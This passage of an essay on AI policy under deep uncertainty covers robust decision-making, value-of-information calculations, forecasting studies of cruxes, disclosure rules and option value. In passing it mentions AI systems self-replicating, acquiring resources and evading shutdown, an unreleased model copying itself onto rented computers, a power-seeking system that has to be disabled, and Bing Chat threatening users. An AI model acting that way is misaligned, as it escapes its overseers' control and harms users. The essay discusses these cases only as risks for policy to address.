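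Leaving out the manageable world also makes capacity measures look less useful. Without it, they beat no new rules by only 1.4 points when the severe world has a 20 per cent chance. In the full table, the concerned observer gives the severe world the same 20 per cent chance, and capacity measures beat no new rules by 8 points.

The next step in RDM would be to revise capacity measures, which fail when the severe world is more than 47 per cent likely. The government could add a standby law that requires permits once tests reveal a defined danger. Suppose this version scores 96 in the benign world and 35 in the severe one. It would then stay within 2 points of the best policy when the severe world is between about 5 and 62 per cent likely. If the tests miss the danger or the law takes effect too late, the payoff in the severe world falls back towards 15, and the government has given up 2 points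 for a law that did nothing. A second round of RDM would therefore examine how often the tests reveal the danger early enough for the law to work.

### Does the method bring probabilities back in?

Some RDM researchers prefer to stop after mapping these ranges and let decision-makers weigh the trade-offs and choose a policy. Others recommend choosing the policy that is good enough over the widest range of futures or beliefs. Mogensen and Thorstad call this rule robust satisficing, after the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that meets a set standard.

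Their first challenge concerns the word "widest". Within the 2-point tolerance, the pause covers 55 of the 100 percentage points, capacity measures cover 47, no new rules 24 and licensing 18, so the rule seems to favour the pause. But this count gives the range from 80 to 90 per cent ten times as much weight as that from 0 to 1, where many forecasters' estimates lie. If each tenfold step from 0.1 to 100 per cent counts equally instead, capacity measures cover about 89 per cent of the range and the pause only 12 per cent, so which policy the rule favours depends on how the range is measured.

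Mogensen and Thorstad worry that any such measure is a probability placed on other probabilities. Leonard Savage, who proposed minimax regret, argued that such higher-order probabilities reduce to ordinary ones. If every value of p between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely, a consistent person should use the average, 50 per cent. Licensing and the pause tie at that value, and the policymaker is again maximising expected value with a single probability, which deep uncertainty was supposed to rule out.

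They reply that no single probability in the set need be the right one. When evidence is thin, the most reasonable opinion may itself be imprecise, and the whole set of probabilities represents it. Measuring part of the set is then like counting votes on a committee, where support from six of ten members does not mean that a motion has a 60 per cent chance of being correct.

Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this reply is. Researchers in the field often describe the probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that correct probabilities exist. RDM studies also usually count futures, not probabilities, and exactly one future will happen, so the reply does not apply to those studies.

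A government can avoid part of the problem by publishing the ranges without adding them up, so that each committee member can check their own belief against the table. It still has to decide which beliefs to include. If it includes only the range of FRI's forecasts, about 0.1 to 20 per cent, then capacity measures and the option of no new rules are acceptable across the whole range, while licensing and the pause are not acceptable anywhere in it.

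### Why settle for good enough?

The second challenge is that a government could want robustness without settling for a policy that is merely good enough. Starr's domain criterion, a rule from the 1960s, selects the policy that is best over the widest range of beliefs. Simon argued for satisficing because searching for the best option takes effort, but Mogensen and Thorstad point out that this reason does not apply when all the options are already known.

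Voting theory gives them a better reason to prefer robust satisficing to the domain criterion. If each belief is a voter, the domain criterion is like plurality voting, where everyone votes for their favourite. Suppose 60 per cent of voters prefer a mix of carbon taxes and subsidies and 40 per cent prefer a tax alone. The mix wins, but if there are two versions of it, its supporters may split 30–30, and the tax wins. Robust satisficing is like approval voting, where people vote for every option they find acceptable. Most supporters of one version would approve of the other too, so offering both does no harm. This matters because officials can divide almost any measure into many slightly different versions.

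Approval voting has this advantage only if the standard for approval does not depend on the menu. RDM studies usually define "good enough" as a small regret, which depends on the menu, as it does under minimax regret. Once the standby law is on the list, licensing is no longer within 2 points of the best at any probability, although licensing itself has not changed. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed threshold. They add that a catastrophe is bad in absolute terms. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it and every policy therefore had zero regret.

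Lempert and colleagues have defended using regret, arguing that leaders want strategies that will not look foolish later compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad give this reason much less weight than protection against changes to the set of available options.

With a fixed threshold, nobody can change the result by proposing a policy they don't expect to win, but whoever sets the threshold can largely determine the result. In the two-world example, the pause qualifies at every probability if "good enough" means an expected payoff of at least 60, but at none if it means at least 61. The policy that is acceptable over the widest range of probabilities, in percentage points, is licensing for thresholds just above 60 up to about 63, capacity measures from there to about 88, and no new rules above that.

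Mogensen and Thorstad reach no firm verdict. They acknowledge that another voting method might be better than approval voting, which would remove the argument for "good enough". They also note that nobody can yet check whether RDM improves decisions about the distant future, because the results won't be known for decades. Existing evaluations cover only how people use and perceive the tools.

### A test across 100 climate models

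A recent climate study is an example of a full-scale test. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) asked how fast the world should cut carbon dioxide emissions when economists disagree about which model to use. They built 100 models by combining five projections of population, economic growth and emissions, two climate models, two estimates of the cost of cutting emissions, and five estimates of the economic damage from warming.

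For each model, they calculated the path of emissions cuts that would be best if that model were correct. They then tested each of the 100 paths in all 100 models and calculated the regret for each of the 10,000 pairs. They treated the choice between models as deep uncertainty and assigned no probabilities to the models. Within each model, they averaged over uncertain quantities that have accepted probabilities, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

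The path with the smallest maximum regret eliminates net emissions by 2050. About 80 per cent of the candidate paths take longer, and 30 per cent take until after 2100. Across all 10,000 pairs, expected peak warming averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C in the worst case. On the most robust path it averages 2.2°C and never exceeds 2.6°C.

Emitting too much usually leads to greater regret than emitting too little. Exceeding the ideal total by about 500 billion tonnes of carbon produces around four times the average regret of falling short by the same amount, and about fifteen times the maximum regret. Regret is highest in models where warming permanently slows economic growth instead of reducing output one year at a time. It also depends heavily on the projections of population and growth. This analysis is useful to governments even if they reject the recommended path, because it shows which scientific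 disputes affect the decision.

Rennels and colleagues compare the robust path with one that maximises average welfare across all the models, treating them as equally likely. The welfare-maximising path reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later than the robust path, and they conclude that aversion to regret justifies faster cuts. They also find that the candidate path with the lowest average regret reaches zero in 2050, as the minimax choice does. They take this as a sign that the result does not depend on the worst case alone.

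This check is less independent than it appears, because average regret and average welfare rank policies in the same order. A policy's average regret is the average of the best scores in each future minus the policy's own average score, and the average of the best scores is the same for every policy. (In the worked example, every policy's average payoff and average regret across the three worlds add up to 81.7.) The two paths chosen by averages should therefore agree, yet they reach zero almost thirty years apart, a gap that aversion to regret cannot explain. One difference is that Rennels and colleagues designed the average-welfare path freely, while the path with the lowest average regret had to be one of the 100 candidates. That restriction may also explain part of the gap between the average-welfare path and the minimax one.

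The set of models may also bias the results toward fast cuts. The five damage estimates differ widely, but the two cost estimates come from the same earlier model and differ only in when the world can start removing more carbon from the air than it emits. A model in which rapid cuts were ruinously expensive would have increased the regret of cutting too fast. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge that few cost models were available. Their paths also never change as people learn more, so the study leaves out RDM's final step of revising a policy and adding signposts.

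### What people have tried for AI

Climate economists could at least choose among published models, but in AI governance, deep-uncertainty methods appear to have produced mostly proposals so far. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a project proposal from 2026, calls for an open model that would generate tens of thousands of futures in which think tanks could test their plans. Its author was not aware of anyone doing such work for AI governance, though scenarios and probability forecasts had multiplied. The proposal also warns that if many organisations relied on the same model, they would all fail in the same unexpected situation.

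Other recent work adopts parts of RDM's approach. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that governments cannot rely on a single forecast of AI progress to 2030, and proposes conditional controls that officials revise regularly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends using forecasts to construct scenarios, with observable triggers for changing them, such as AI systems being able to complete multi-week software projects on their own. Like RDM, these recommendations frame uncertainties and use signposts, but they do not include the simulation that RDM runs between those two steps.

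The nearest thing to an application is a pilot by Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They asked which abilities a government would need in an AI crisis, such as shutting down a system or coordinating with other countries. They covered four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, and the use of AI to seize power, carry out a biological attack or carry out a cyberattack. For each, they combined three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm was intended, to produce eight scenarios.

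The team then rated abilities by hand in each scenario. They asked whether an ability applied, whether a government could use it in time without special preparation, whether anything else could replace it, how effective it would be, and how much harm it might do to others. They then ranked the abilities under five decision rules. One rule, which they call "no-regret", counts the scenarios where an ability helps without serious side effects. Another counts only the scenarios where the ability would stop the crisis.

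Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost every rule. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if this result holds up, governments could begin to prepare before agreeing on how cautious to be. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive abilities, which favoured a different investment. Containing the deployment of an AI system was decisive in 32 per cent of scenarios, the highest share, while mobilising institutions was decisive in just 4 per cent.

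The results are very preliminary. The team rated only 13 of its 65 abilities, each at most twice, and does not put much weight on the ranking. Some of the agreement between the five rules comes from their using the same effectiveness ratings. More importantly for low-regret policy, every scenario is a crisis on at least a national scale, and the ratings do not include the cost of building an ability. The pilot therefore cannot show that an ability would be worth having if AI turned out to be harmless, so its "no-regret" label is a weaker standard than the strict test.

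### Can scenario exercises replace a model?

RDM needs a model that plausibly connects policies to outcomes, though the model does not have to predict the future. Robalino and Lempert could rule out any version of their model that failed to reproduce fifty years of economic history. Past data could similarly constrain a model of how fast AI improves or how quickly firms adopt it. But there are no data on how far a licensing system would reduce the chance of a catastrophe, so a modeller would have to guess, and running the model 10,000 times would not provide evidence for that guess.

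Scenario exercises can do part of this testing. In a tabletop exercise, participants play officials, company executives and others as an imagined crisis unfolds. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) drew on five such exercises at RAND, along with interviews and published research, to study how businesses and civil society could help manage the risks of very powerful AI. Exercises are good at revealing gaps in preparation. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented computers. Officials can ask who would notice, which agency would be responsible and what legal power it would have to shut the model down, without first estimating how likely the scenario is.

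However, a handful of scenarios can easily mislead planners. Twelve of the fifteen scenarios that the US government once used for national emergency planning involved terrorism, which skewed the list of abilities drawn from them. Britain kept an influenza pandemic at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020 and did not prepare for a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Combining features systematically, as in the AI pilot, makes such gaps easier to see, but only for the features someone thought to include.

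Tabletop exercises also cannot measure how much a policy gains or loses, and the choice between stricter policies depends on those amounts. In the two-world example, licensing scores 40 in the severe world and is within 2 points of the best policy when the probability of that world is between 37 and 55 per cent. If licensing scored 20 there, it would not be within 2 points at any probability. If it scored 60, as much as the pause, it would be within 2 points from 25 to 100 per cent. Someone choosing between licensing and a pause therefore needs to know how much protection licensing would provide, which participants in an exercise can only assume.

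## When is it worth paying for information before acting?

A government that doesn't know how dangerous AI is, or how much protection licensing would give, can try to find out before choosing a policy. Studies and tests cost money and take time, and decision theorists judge whether they are worth it by asking what the government would do differently once it had the results. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing, and it is zero if no possible finding would change the choice.

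### What certainty would be worth

Nobody should pay more for a study than they would pay to know the truth outright. That upper limit is the value of perfect information:

VPI = Σ p(s) × [max over c of w(c, s)] − max over c of [Σ p(s) × w(c, s)].

The first term is the expected payoff of someone who will learn which world is real and then choose the best policy for it. The second is the expected payoff of the best policy chosen without that knowledge.

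In the worked example, whose numbers are invented, a fully informed government would choose the policy with the highest payoff in each world. The concerned observer therefore expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 85 + 0.2 × 60 = 87.5 points with perfect information. Without it, they expect at most 76, by choosing capacity measures, so the information is worth 11.5 points to them. The sceptic expects 99.2 points with perfect information and 97.9 without it, so it is worth only 1.3 points to them.

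The two would also want to know different things. The concerned observer gets 9 of their 11.5 points from the severe world, where knowing the truth would make them switch to a pause. The sceptic gets nearly all of their 1.3 points from the manageable world, where they would switch to licensing.

The value of information also depends on the decision rule. Under maximin, even perfect information is worth nothing, because an informed government could still learn that it is in the severe world and get 60 points, which the pause guarantees anyway. A government using this rule therefore has no reason to fund research that might rule out the severe world. Under minimax regret, perfect information would cut the largest regret from 20 points to zero.

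### A test with false alarms

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose evaluators have a test that raises an alarm 80 per cent of the time in the severe world and 10 per cent of the time in the other two. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the severe world after an alarm:

P(severe | alarm) = P(alarm | severe) × P(severe) / P(alarm).

After an alarm, the concerned observer's probability is 0.16 / 0.24, or 67 per cent, and the pause becomes the best choice. Without an alarm, it drops to about 5 per cent, and the observer keeps capacity measures, with an expected payoff of 87.2. The observer expects an alarm 24 per cent of the time, so the expected payoff with the test is 0.24 × 60 + 0.76 × 87.2 = 80.7, which is 4.7 points higher than without it.

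For the sceptic, an alarm raises the probability of the severe world only from 0.1 to about 0.8 per cent, because nearly every alarm they expect would be false. They would still prefer no new rules after an alarm, so the test is worth nothing to them. Even a test that never missed the severe world would not help, since an alarm would raise the probability only to 1 per cent.

The sceptic may have reason to oppose the test as well as ignore it. Suppose the concerned observer runs the government and will respond to any alarm with a pause. In the benign world, each false alarm then leads to an outcome 38 points worse than capacity measures would. The sceptic expects the test to leave the country 3.7 points worse off.

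The table gives the same calculations for other tests, all of which detect their target 80 per cent of the time.

| Test | Value to concerned observer | Value to sceptic | Effect the sceptic expects if the concerned observer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe world, 10% false alarms | 4.7 | 0 | −3.7 |
| Severe world, 1% false alarms | 7.0 | 0.003 | −0.3 |
| Severe world, 0.1% false alarms | 7.2 | 0.01 | about 0 |
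| Manageable world, 10% false alarms | 0.8 | 0.6 | −1.5 |

These figures suggest that only some research can win support from both sides of the AI debate, though people often propose more research in general as common ground. Reducing a test's false alarm rate from 10 to 0.1 per cent removes almost all of the sceptic's reason to object and brings the two observers' responses closer. After an alarm, the sceptic would adopt capacity measures if the rate were 1 per cent, and licensing if it were 0.1 per cent. The sceptic still wouldn't pay much for such a test, because they think it will almost certainly find nothing, but the two could agree beforehand on what an alarm would mean.

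A test for the manageable world is worth about as much to the sceptic as to the concerned observer, but they would respond to an alarm differently. The sceptic would choose capacity measures and the concerned observer would choose licensing, so the sceptic would still worry about who makes the decision.

### Which findings would move forecasters?

In a 2023 FRI study of sceptics and concerned participants, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for "cruxes", real findings that could do what the invented test does. For each candidate question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes by 2030, and the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if it was. The researchers then calculated the chance of catastrophe that each person's estimates implied if the answer was no.

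They ranked the questions by a measure that they also call value of information, but it differs from the value calculated above. It is how much an answer would be expected to move someone's belief, whether or not it would change any decision. In their example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent, and the chance that AI systems will copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35 per cent. If they do, her estimate of the risk will rise to 28 per cent, and if they don't, it will fall to 15.7 per cent. This question would give her about 2 per cent of what she would learn from being told for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. That is low in absolute terms, but it would place the question among the best that the concerned group found.

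The table shows median scores on the same scale for some of the highest-ranked questions, and for two that turned out not to matter.

| Question, resolving by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0% |
| Evaluators find that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
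| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters think a technology able to cause extinction will almost certainly exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 0% | 0% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 0% | 0% |

A government can commission the evaluation in the third row, unlike a change of mind among researchers or superforecasters. The question in that row refers to METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or to a similar group. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, this question would have resolved more of their disagreement than any other. The median concerned participant gave a positive finding a 25 per cent chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1 per cent. Sceptics generally distrusted theoretical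 arguments for AI risk but said they would respond to a demonstration.

In the one pair the study describes in detail, a sceptic called Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent, and a second person, called Yael, put it at 22.9 per cent. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5 per cent while Blake's barely moved, widening the gap. If they found nothing, Yael's would fall to 19.4 per cent, narrowing it. Answering the question therefore reduces disagreement mainly by reassuring concerned people when evaluators find nothing.

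By Yael's own forecasts, these two changes average out to zero. The expected gap shrinks only because Rosenberg and colleagues weighted the two outcomes by a compromise between the pair's forecasts, which made a positive finding about 22 per cent likely, compared with Yael's 31.5 per cent. In general, two people can expect a finding to reduce the gap between their estimates, in percentage points, only if they disagree about how likely that finding is. Anyone designing a study to settle the argument about AI should therefore start by asking both sides what they think it will find.

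Predicting different results is not enough, as the question about compulsory testing shows. The median concerned participant thought an American testing requirement was 80 per cent likely by 2030 and the median sceptic 10 per cent, but neither would revise their estimate of the risk if it happened. They may still have thought testing useful. Most participants seem to have considered what else would probably be true if the event occurred, and a government might require testing because AI had become more alarming. The reassurance from the rule and the alarm from its cause could cancel out.

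Large changes in belief may not affect policy either. A positive finding by evaluators would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per cent, but in the worked example the sceptic would prefer no new rules until the probability of the severe world reached about 6 per cent. A much smaller proportional change could alter the concerned observer's choice. FRI's rankings show which questions forecasters would find informative, but a government would still have to work out which answers would change its policy.

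These scores are rough because the groups were small and participants spent about ten minutes on most questions. People could also interpret the same answer differently. One sceptic pointed out that a model might have all three abilities in the evaluators' question "but only barely", and that the discovery would probably lead developers to strengthen their safeguards. Some concerned participants thought a positive finding would reassure them, because it would mean evaluators had noticed the danger in time.

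### Growing questions on a tree

Between May 2022 and October 2023, FRI developed another way to find informative questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) describes interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each interviewee first estimated the chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100. They then named an event that would change this estimate considerably and had at least a 10 per cent chance of happening. The interviewer could then ask them to suppose the event had happened and name another, which produced a branching tree of events.

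The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters rated them. These five questions were rated highest in a comparison with popular ones from forecasting websites. The figures are again percentages of what an oracle would provide.

| Question | Mean score |
|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffective | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of money, movement, votes or other rights | 3.55% |
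| Revenue from deep learning, the main technique behind current AI | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable an AI system that was seeking power | 1.59% |
| Pathogens capable of causing extinction become feasible | 1.37% |

The best of the popular questions scored 0.28 per cent. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The comparison is limited because forecasting websites don't choose questions for what they reveal about extinction, and eight raters is a very small sample. All the experts were highly concerned about AI and all the superforecasters were fairly sceptical, so McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether differences between the groups came from their training or their views.

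The top two questions also pose a problem for anyone who wants early warning. The second, for example, would resolve positively if AI systems in some country froze assets affecting at least 1 per cent of the population for more than a year. By then, a government would already have failed to prevent a disaster. The experts gave more weight to earlier signs, such as what AI systems can do and whether researchers have aligned them with human intentions, but superforecasters found evidence of actual harm the most persuasive. A government that waits for evidence that would convince a sceptic may therefore have to wait until after the harm.

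Neither study can yet show whose near-term forecasts were better, because most of the questions remain open until 2030 or later. In Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), FRI also posted its ultimate question and four of the most informative indicators on a public forecasting site and invited people to forecast how each indicator would affect the risk. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking, as the answers come in, whether forecasters revise their estimates as they predicted. People who say a finding would change their minds may come up with a reason to discount it when it arrives.

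### Should governments go looking for evidence?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject forecasts of extinction as a basis for policy, but they still want governments to make reducing uncertainty "a first-rate policy goal" (*AI as Normal Technology*, Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and they doubt that experts will ever agree about catastrophic risk.

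Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals concentrate on what people do with AI after its release. Researchers know very little about how criminals and hostile groups actually use it, and databases of AI incidents rely on news reports, which cover only what journalists notice. Narayanan and Kapoor would fund research to fill these gaps and require some monitoring by law. They would also have governments tell researchers which evidence would be useful, as several official bodies have done by asking how much risk an openly released model adds compared with a proprietary one. When assessing any AI policy, they would consider how it affects the evidence researchers can collect. For example, releasing a model openly lets outside researchers study it but makes it harder to monitor how people use it.

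Calculating the value of information requires the probabilities that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust, but officials can do the most useful part of the calculation without those probabilities. Before commissioning a study, they can list the possible results and what they would do after each. If they would do the same thing after every result, the study is worthless for that decision, however likely each result is.

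Casper and colleagues go further and argue that ignorance about AI is itself a reason to pass certain laws. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

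The 15 "evidence-seeking" objectives include government institutes to study AI, registration of the most advanced systems, risk assessments by developers and outsiders, incident reports, and protection for whistleblowers. Nine of the 15 only require developers to document something.

Casper and colleagues argue that developers won't produce this information unprompted. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and management decisions behind them, though such a report could have helped other researchers. Companies may even avoid recording dangers internally, because lawyers commonly advise them that an engineer's email about a possible defect could help the other side in a lawsuit. If the law required documentation and courts could compare developers' records,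 keeping careful ones would protect a company.

A small change to the disclosure rules can greatly change what outsiders learn. Suppose a developer publishes only reassuring test results. Outsiders who know that it ran a test can infer from its silence that the result was bad. Otherwise, they can't distinguish a bad result from a test that never took place. Requiring developers to announce tests in advance would therefore give outsiders some information even if developers could keep the results private.

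Casper and colleagues anticipate the objection that the objectives would burden developers. They reply that the largest companies have already committed to the most demanding ones, such as risk assessments, and that unnecessary paperwork for some companies is "practically negligible" compared with the possible harms from AI. But the paperwork is negligible by comparison only if those harms are reasonably likely, which the sceptic disputes. In the worked example, a loss of 2 points in the benign world is enough for the sceptic to reject capacity measures.

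The other objection is that disclosure will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers. Decision theory supports a stronger reply, that requiring disclosure helps policymakers choose a policy only if something disclosed could change their choice. A developer's fear of stricter rules is still rational, since information that helps the public can harm the firm that provides it. A sceptic who expects officials to overreact to weak evidence also has grounds for concern, as the false-alarm example shows.

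### The case for demanding evidence first

Many people want strong evidence before governments restrict AI. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, he said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. In an article that Casper and colleagues criticise, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argue that policymakers should pursue "highly committal" policies only for risks that meet a high evidentiary standard.

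People can support a high standard for restrictions without thinking AI is safe. A restriction imposes burdens as soon as it takes effect, but its benefits may never come. Rules written too early can also write the wrong categories into law. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a law might label all uses of AI in insurance as high-risk, even though these uses range from automated decisions about people's claims to software that reads scanned text. Their argument about legitimacy also favours a high standard.

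Casper and colleagues object that the available evidence is biased. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and technology companies fund or employ many of them. An unprecedented danger leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and they say this record contributed to engineers neglecting warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because even if each flight had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, nine in a row would succeed 39 per cent of the time.

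Evidence can also be biased toward overstating risk. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that AI safety research concentrates on the harmful things a model can do and neglects whether anyone uses it to do them. A laboratory demonstration may then exaggerate the danger outside the laboratory. Both kinds of bias are reasons to gather better evidence, but a government can't infer from either whether to err on the side of caution in the meantime.

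Casper and colleagues also warn that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In their tobacco and fossil-fuel examples, companies funded research that cast doubt on the harm from their products, then cited that doubt as a reason to wait. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later described a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues add that five of the 17 people behind the Bommasani article had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not originally list. Readers should know about such ties, but they do not show that the article's argument is wrong, and Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion about restrictions.

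The two camps are closer than their slogans. Bommasani and colleagues ask for strong evidence only before highly committal policies, and Casper and colleagues concede that thin evidence can justify postponing some such policies. Bommasani and colleagues also call for a registry, testing and incident reports, but Casper and colleagues complain that they do not say what regulators should do to bring these about. The main dispute is therefore whether governments should compel developers to provide information now.

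### How strong must the evidence be?

A single standard of evidence for all AI policy would make little sense, because some policies do more harm than others if the evidence is misleading. Statisticians measure the strength of a finding by its likelihood ratio, which here is how many times more likely the finding is in the severe world than in the other two. An alarm from the original test has a likelihood ratio of 80 / 10, or 8. The table shows the minimum ratio at which each observer in the worked example would choose a given policy.

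| | Capacity measures | Licensing | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 61 | 674 | 1,011 |
| Concerned observer | no new evidence needed | 1.5 | 4.4 |

The sceptic needs evidence about 11 times as strong for licensing as for capacity measures. This supports the distinction between process and substantive rules, since someone who demands very strong evidence before restricting AI can consistently accept disclosure and testing on much weaker evidence. But it does not show that the sceptic should accept those measures with no new evidence, as Casper and colleagues would like.

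The table also shows why arguments about standards of proof are often arguments about prior beliefs. Both observers have the same payoffs and follow the same rule, yet a finding that would justify a pause for the concerned observer would not justify even an incident-reporting law for the sceptic. The sceptic may seem to be stalling and the concerned observer may seem credulous, but both are applying the rule consistently.

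Replication can help close this gap. If two tests are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so two alarms from tests as good as the original have a combined ratio of 64. That is just enough for the sceptic to adopt capacity measures. A third alarm would not be enough for licensing, but a fourth would be enough for even a pause. The ratios multiply only if the tests fail for different reasons, so two laboratories that ask a model the same badly designed questions should count as one test.

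Nobody knows the likelihood ratio of a test for catastrophic AI. Evaluators can't measure how often it would detect the severe world, because they have no confirmed cases to try it on. They can roughly estimate its false-alarm rate by running it on older systems that years of use have shown to be fairly harmless, though newer systems may behave differently. The false-alarm rate is the more useful of the two numbers in the worked example, because the sceptic ignores a test with frequent false alarms even if it never misses the severe world.

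## Does waiting keep options open or close them?

A government that waits for better evidence assumes it will still be able to act when the evidence arrives. Its ability to act then depends on which steps are irreversible. Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open until more information arrives "option value."

The idea goes back to two papers from 1974. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed a government's decision whether to develop a natural area. If the government preserves the land, it can still develop it later, but if it develops the land, it cannot restore the wilderness should people turn out to value it more than expected. Arrow and Fisher showed that this asymmetry counts against developing now, even for a government that is indifferent to risk. Claude Henry similarly showed that someone who replaces uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible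 option too often.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one example, a company can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $200 today, and next year the price will move to either $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now brings an expected profit of $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises raises the expected profit to $773, even though the company misses the first year's sales.

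The company should wait because it cannot get its money back once it builds, will soon learn something that bears on the decision, and loses little in the meantime. If it could resell the factory at cost, it should build at once. If no news about the price were coming, it would have no reason to wait.

### Irreversible steps on both sides

This reasoning seems to favour restricting AI until people understand it better, and some of the steps that worry people are permanent. When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers needed to run the model, people copy them and the developer cannot recall every copy. Theft of the weights has the same effect. Losing control of a highly capable AI system might be even harder to reverse. A government that does nothing may therefore lose options because of what others do.

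Restrictions can be hard to reverse too. *Radical Optionality* warns that regulatory regimes tend to be harder to change than people expect. California's SB 1047, for example, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the legislature passing it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose base model's final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the threshold would have required a new bill. A law against regulation can be just as hard to reverse. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. If the ban had passed, Congress would have been unlikely to repeal it later, because it passes so few laws.

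Delay also harms people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that advanced AI might help to cure. A treatment that arrives ten years late can't help the people who died in the meantime. A country that pauses alone may also lose its lead to a less careful rival and never regain it.

Option value is therefore a reason to choose whichever step leaves more room for correction, regardless of which side of the AI debate proposes it. The design of a policy affects how much room there is. A developer can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has published. A licensing law that expires after three years is easier to abandon than one that stays in force until the legislature repeals it.

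### Preparing first and deciding later

A second version of the worked example, again with invented numbers, separates preparing from acting. In the first stage, the government decides whether to spend c points on staff, tests, reporting channels and legal powers. In the second, it learns which world it is in. A prepared government learns this in time to adopt the best policy for that world. An unprepared one responds late, which is harmful in every world except the benign one.

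| | Benign world | Manageable world | Severe world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared | 100 − c | 85 − c | 60 − c |
| Unprepared | 100 | 70 | 20 |

Preparing gains 15 points in the manageable world and 40 in the severe one, so its expected benefit is

15 × P(manageable) + 40 × P(severe) − c.

The sceptic should prepare if c, the number of points lost by preparing, is below 0.775, and the concerned observer should prepare if it is below 12.5. Nearly all of the sceptic's threshold comes from the manageable world. If c is 2 points, which is what capacity measures lose in the benign world, the concerned observer should prepare and the sceptic should not.

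Both limits assume that a warning always arrives in time and the government acts on it. If that happens only half the time, the limits halve, to about 0.39 and 6.25 points. A warning might fail because the tests miss the danger, the harm comes too suddenly, or officials see the evidence and do nothing.

The quality of the warning also determines whether preparing is low-regret. With reliable warnings, a prepared government's regret is only c in every world. Without them, its regret is c + 40 in the severe world, because it has spent c on preparing and still responds late.

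People may therefore consider AI equally dangerous but disagree about whether to pause immediately or prepare and wait. Suppose only the benign and severe worlds are possible and preparing costs 2 points. If a warning always comes in time, the severe world must be more than 95 per cent likely for an immediate pause to be better than preparing. If a warning comes in time only half the time, the threshold falls to 63 per cent.

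### How fast should AI spread?

In the two-stage example, learning is a single event. Economists have also modelled how quickly an economy should adopt AI while it gradually learns about the danger, and they have reached opposite conclusions.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy whose industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may be dangerous. If it is dangerous, a disaster will strike at some unknown time and harm every industry that has switched, and some of those industries will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. In their numerical illustration, society initially puts the probability of danger at 20 per cent. Under Bayes' rule, this falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 per cent after 40.

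An industry should switch when

yearly gain from switching > μ × λ × η × loss from getting stuck.

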